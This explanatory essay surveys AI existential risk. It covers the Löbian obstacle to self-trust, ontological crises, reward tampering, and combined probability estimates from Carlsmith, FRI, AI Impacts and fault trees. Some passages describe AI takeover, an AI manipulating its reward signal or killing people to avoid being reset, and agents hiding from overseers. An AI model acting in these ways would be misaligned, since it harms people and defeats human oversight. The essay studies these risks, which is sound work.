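Let *X* be "poisoning the air is safe". To trust its successor, the first AI would have to prove that if the proof system they share can prove *X*, then *X* is true. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove *X*. The same goes for every other action, however deadly. A sound system can't prove that deadly actions are safe, so the first AI can't prove that its successor is trustworthy.

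An AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system of logic, but then each generation would prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to build an endless series of AIs that avoids this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of its own code an AI may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two systems of logic that avoid the obstacle while still giving a reasonable account of knowledge and belief.

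Using probabilities is another way around this problem. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. Suppose someone asks it how likely a statement is, given that it will later consider the statement more than 95% likely. In the long run, it will answer at least 95%, even if it now thinks the statement is unlikely, except when the statement is a paradoxical one about its own future beliefs. The reasoner can therefore trust its later self without proving that it will always be right.

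An AI might trust its later beliefs without fully trusting its later decisions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when an AI that reasons with probabilities would want to leave its later self alone. In one of their examples, an AI chooses twice between a green button and a red one, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it may press red both times and miss the larger reward, so it would have a reason to change itself. To prove that such an AI won't want to change itself, they have to assume that it never faces such problems, and they consider that assumption too strong.

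Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by learning from statistics instead of reasoning by logic. It adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is a strong objection to treating the Löbian obstacle as a forecast, since the language models of 2026 act without first needing a proof. Yudkowsky accepted that the work was far from realistic AI, but argued that anyone who couldn't solve the simple version of the problem was unlikely to solve the real one.

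Even an AI that did reason by proof wouldn't have to halt at the Löbian obstacle, because it could keep its existing code and continue to rule. The obstacle is a proven limit on certain formal reasoners, but nobody has proved the several further steps that would lead from it to the AI shutting down and then to human extinction.

### A new picture of the world

An AI might also lose track of its goal when its understanding of the world changes. Suppose programmers tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI later adopts quantum physics, its new picture of the world may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the goal would have no obvious meaning. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

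His solution is to match each state in the new picture with the most similar states in the old one, judging by what the AI would see and how its actions would change things. The AI then values the new state as it valued the old ones. De Blanc tried this on an AI whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The AI's old picture of the corridor had four positions, and its new one had five. The method matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the AI's goal was still to stand there. It matched the new middle position about equally with the two old middle ones.

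De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models of the world. But people often do something similar without a formal method. Engineers still use temperature even though physicists have revised their theories of atoms, and parents still love their children after learning about genes.

A bad translation of the goal could be more dangerous than a halt. An AI that had to protect people might come to see them as patterns of information, and decide that storing a record of everyone was protection enough. As an example of a halt, *A Map* describes a paperclip maximiser that adopts a theory of physics in which everything possible already exists, concludes that the number of paperclips is infinite and can't change, and stops. Turchin calls this argument simplistic and gives it only as an illustration.

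### Rewarding itself

Programmers could avoid an ontological crisis by defining the goal as a high number on the AI's reward signal, which means the same thing however the AI models the world. De Blanc dislikes this solution because the AI might manipulate the signal instead of doing anything useful. Eurisko had this kind of problem when one of its rules interfered with the program's internal measure of success. Turchin and Denkenberger think the danger would grow with each round of self-improvement.

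They expect an AI that rewarded itself either to stop acting on the world or to keep building more memory to hold a larger reward. The second outcome could be as bad as the paperclip maximiser. Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number the AI can store, so an AI that always wanted a larger number would never have enough memory. Even an AI satisfied with a fixed maximum might kill people to make sure nobody ever reset it.

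An AI whose goal concerned the outside world would have good reason not to tamper with its reward. If its goal were to keep people healthy, it could predict that raising its own reward wouldn't cure anyone. Tampering is therefore plausible for an AI whose goal is the reward signal itself, but much less so for one that uses the signal only as evidence of how well it is doing.

### Reasons to give up

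Turchin and Denkenberger's last group of causes is "philosophical landmines", ideas that might make an AI halt, loop forever or become dangerous. One comes from the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no one can work out what they ought to do from facts alone. An AI might conclude that its goals were arbitrary and stop. Turchin thinks pain, instinct and emotion protect people from this, but that an AI that could edit its own code might simplify its goals until none were left.

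But if facts can't give an AI a reason to continue, they can't give it a reason to stop either. An AI that still wanted to protect people would also have a reason to keep that goal. It could accept that nobody can prove its goals correct and pursue them anyway, as people do.

An AI might also doubt its own existence. A calculation gives the same answer whether or not anyone runs it, so the AI couldn't use its own reasoning to tell whether it was real. This doubt shouldn't stop it from acting. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that it exists, and acting would save *n* lives if it does, then acting saves *pn* lives on average, while doing nothing saves none.

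If the universe already contains an infinite amount of good, adding more leaves the total infinite, so an AI that compared totals would find every action equally pointless. An AI that compared only the differences its actions made could avoid this in simple cases, but philosophers don't agree on a rule that covers every case.

Finally, an AI might stop because it had achieved its goals. *A Map* takes this idea from a Russian-language blogger who thought that a powerful enough AI would complete any set of goals in a finite time. He suggested that this could explain why people have never seen signs of alien civilisations, but Turchin doubts that it is the full explanation. Many goals, such as keeping people safe, have no natural end. Before stopping, an AI with that goal would have to arrange for people to stay safe without it.

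These philosophical halts are speculation, since no capable AI has ever stopped for such a reason. The best protection against them would be for some communities to always grow their own food, run their own machines and do without implants, which a ruling AI that cared about people could ensure. A few hundred thousand people living this way would make extinction much less likely if the AI stopped for any reason, including a hardware fault or a bad update.

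## How likely is extinction at each stage?

People face the risk at each stage only if they have survived the earlier ones. For example, the breakdown of a ruling AI can cause extinction only if people have already survived narrow AI, the take-off and the takeover. The overall risk therefore isn't simply the sum of a separate percentage for each stage.

### Combining the stages

Suppose there is a chance *p* that AI causes extinction before it can improve itself. If it doesn't, there is a chance *t* that one or more AIs later take over. If they do, there is a chance *e* that everyone dies during the takeover. If some people survive that, there is a chance *k* that everyone dies afterwards, whether the ruling AI kills them or breaks down. The total risk is then

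*p* + (1 − *p*) × *t* × (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *k*)

As an example with invented values, let *p* be 1%, *t* 10%, *e* 20% and *k* 50%. The chance of extinction is then 1% before self-improvement, about 2% during a takeover and about 4% afterwards, for a total of about 7%. The table shows how the total changes if one value is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Value changed | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
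|---|---|---|
| Extinction before self-improvement (*p*) | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Takeover (*t*) | 4.0% | 12.9% |
| Everyone dies during the takeover (*e*) | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Everyone dies afterwards (*k*) | 5.0% | 10.9% |

The chance of a takeover has the largest effect on the total because both later kinds of extinction depend on it. The chance of early extinction, *p*, has little effect here only because it starts at 1%. Raising it to 10% would bring the total to about 15%.

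The formula leaves out some routes to extinction. An AI that tried to take over and failed might still kill everyone, for example by carrying out a doomsday threat. Slow displacement could happen without a takeover, and a cult could still misuse AI after self-improvement had begun.

Failed attempts by AIs to gain power could also make people safer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks people might contain AIs that stole money or seized infrastructure, then respond with product recalls, new laws or bans. Nuclear accidents had a similar effect on nuclear power. But people might respond too late if AI were improving very quickly, and careful companies might fall behind reckless ones if safer systems cost more.

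### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith also made one of the best-known estimates of the risk. In 2021 he divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
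|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is advanced, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do great harm | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
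| **All six are true** | **5%** | **1%** |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%, but by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' numbers multiply to 0.2%, which is lower than their overall figure because each row combines many people's answers separately.

Neither total is a probability of extinction, because people could survive what Carlsmith calls an existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. His first five premises correspond roughly to *t* in the formula and multiply to 5.4%. None of his six premises corresponds to *e* or *k*. If a takeover led to extinction a quarter of the time, as Greenblatt estimates, Carlsmith's original numbers would imply about a 1.4% chance of extinction by this route.

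### What the surveys measured

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions and tried to improve one another's. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI specialists put it at 12%.

Participants also estimated the chance of literal extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they considered AI the most likely cause, perhaps because it could hunt down survivors. Ord's 16% estimate for all causes was 16 times the superforecasters' total and 2.5 times the specialists', which implies totals of about 1% and 6%. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. ChatGPT was released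 a month later, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

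AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

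About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, since those companies publish less than they used to. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, judging by the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was framed, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes.

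Who is asked can affect the result even more. When organisers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% before a summit in February 2026.

Experts' risk estimates depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. These estimates include catastrophes far short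 of extinction, since killing 10% of today's population would leave about 7.4 billion people alive.

| Source | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (specialists) |
| AI Impacts survey of December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
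| FRI panel of 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |

Some studies use "catastrophe" for disasters much smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. A financial loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

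Individual researchers have given much higher estimates of extinction itself. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50%, without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These personal judgements are weak evidence of what AI researchers as a group believe.

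None of these estimates divides the risk by Turchin and Denkenberger's stages. FRI divides its forecasts by date and speed of progress, while Carlsmith divides his by premise. The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected AI to take control but spare everyone could give the same answer as one who expected it to kill everyone.

### Do long arguments distort the estimate?

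Dividing an argument into many steps can make its conclusion look unlikely. If six things must all go wrong and each has a 60% chance, the chance of disaster is under 5%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds steps to Carlsmith's argument by treating an AI's consistent goals and its awareness of its situation as separate claims. Each extra step with a 90% chance lowers the overall probability by a tenth.

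Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but Carlsmith acknowledges that people may find it hard to imagine that they have. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, *t* is 18% and *k* is 90%. If it is easy, *t* is 2% and *k* is 10%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but with the earlier values of *p* and *e* the total risk is about 9.5%, not 7%. A takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard, so *k* should be 82% instead of the 50% average.

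The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks Carlsmith may also bias people towards low estimates by asking how a catastrophe could happen. He would rather ask how people could reach a point where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting there would be only 53%. Soares, who raised a similar objection, put the chance of catastrophe above 77%.

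But people may be able to recover from a mistake, so success doesn't necessarily require every step to go right. Both methods can therefore exaggerate if they treat every step as essential.

A long list of dangers can make the risk look too large. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen scenarios. If 36 scenarios were independent and each had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 52%. But many of their scenarios require a takeover, so they aren't independent. If a takeover has a 10% chance, the combined chance of those scenarios can't be above 10%, however many there are.

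### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In 2017, Barrett and Baum suggested using them for AI. Turchin and Denkenberger explain that this approach combines the ways AI can fail with the ways its safeguards can fail.

A fault tree multiplies probabilities when several things must all go wrong. When either of two independent failures is enough, with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one is

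1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of acquiring dangerous goals through a training mistake and a 5% chance of acquiring them because an employee secretly changes its goals. The chance of at least one is 24%. If a takeover also requires tests to miss the problem and confinement to fail, and each has a 50% chance, the chance of a takeover is 6%. Counting only the chain of events that starts with the training mistake would give 5%, because that leaves out the employee.

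Safeguards can also share a weakness. If one careless company ran both the tests and the confinement, the two might always fail together. With a 50% chance of both failing, the risk of takeover would be 12% instead of 6%.

A fault tree therefore avoids some of the problems of both chains and lists, but its result still depends on which routes people include and what probabilities they choose. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole route, and add that blocking one route may leave others open.

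### Does the risk peak during the take-off?

Turchin and Denkenberger think the danger peaks before an AI gains global power, but in the example with invented values, extinction is twice as likely after a takeover as during it. It would be more likely during the takeover only if

*e* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If *k* is 50%, *e* would have to be above a third. Greenblatt's estimates also put most of the extinction risk after AIs have taken over.

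Their claim is more plausible if it means the risk per year. If the 2% risk during the takeover were spread over two years and the 4% risk afterwards over 20, the yearly risk would be about 1% during the takeover and 0.2% afterwards. The claim also covers the end of civilisation, which a violent bid for power could cause even if some people survived. Most deaths might still come after the takeover, but by then people would have lost most of their ability to prevent them.

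### Where informed people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what its effects will be, and much less about present facts or values. The method has limits, because the models had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection.

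Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual progress, with time to develop countermeasures, and thinks discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks control of a superintelligence would have to work perfectly forever, because people wouldn't get a second chance.

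Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed about recovery. The superforecasters thought each of his first three premises was more likely than he did, but they were much more doubtful about two later ones, that AI would do great harm and that it would then permanently disempower people. Replacing only his probabilities for those two premises with theirs lowers his total from about 5% to 0.25%. FRI's 2026 forecasts for 2100 vary fivefold with the speed of AI progress. Better evidence on recovery and speed could therefore change the estimates more than further examples of ways AI might kill people.

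Discussion alone may not settle these disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who were either concerned or sceptical about AI risk. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the two groups considered different questions decisive, though they disagreed less about the distant future than about this century. Koçak and colleagues note that months of discussion produced little agreement. Sarma and colleagues write that even people with similar training who work together and study the same data often reach very different conclusions. The field also has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show whose judgement is most reliable.

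OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that people can recover from failures, but only weak evidence that they could stop a more capable AI that, unlike the agents in the break-in, was trying hard to hide.
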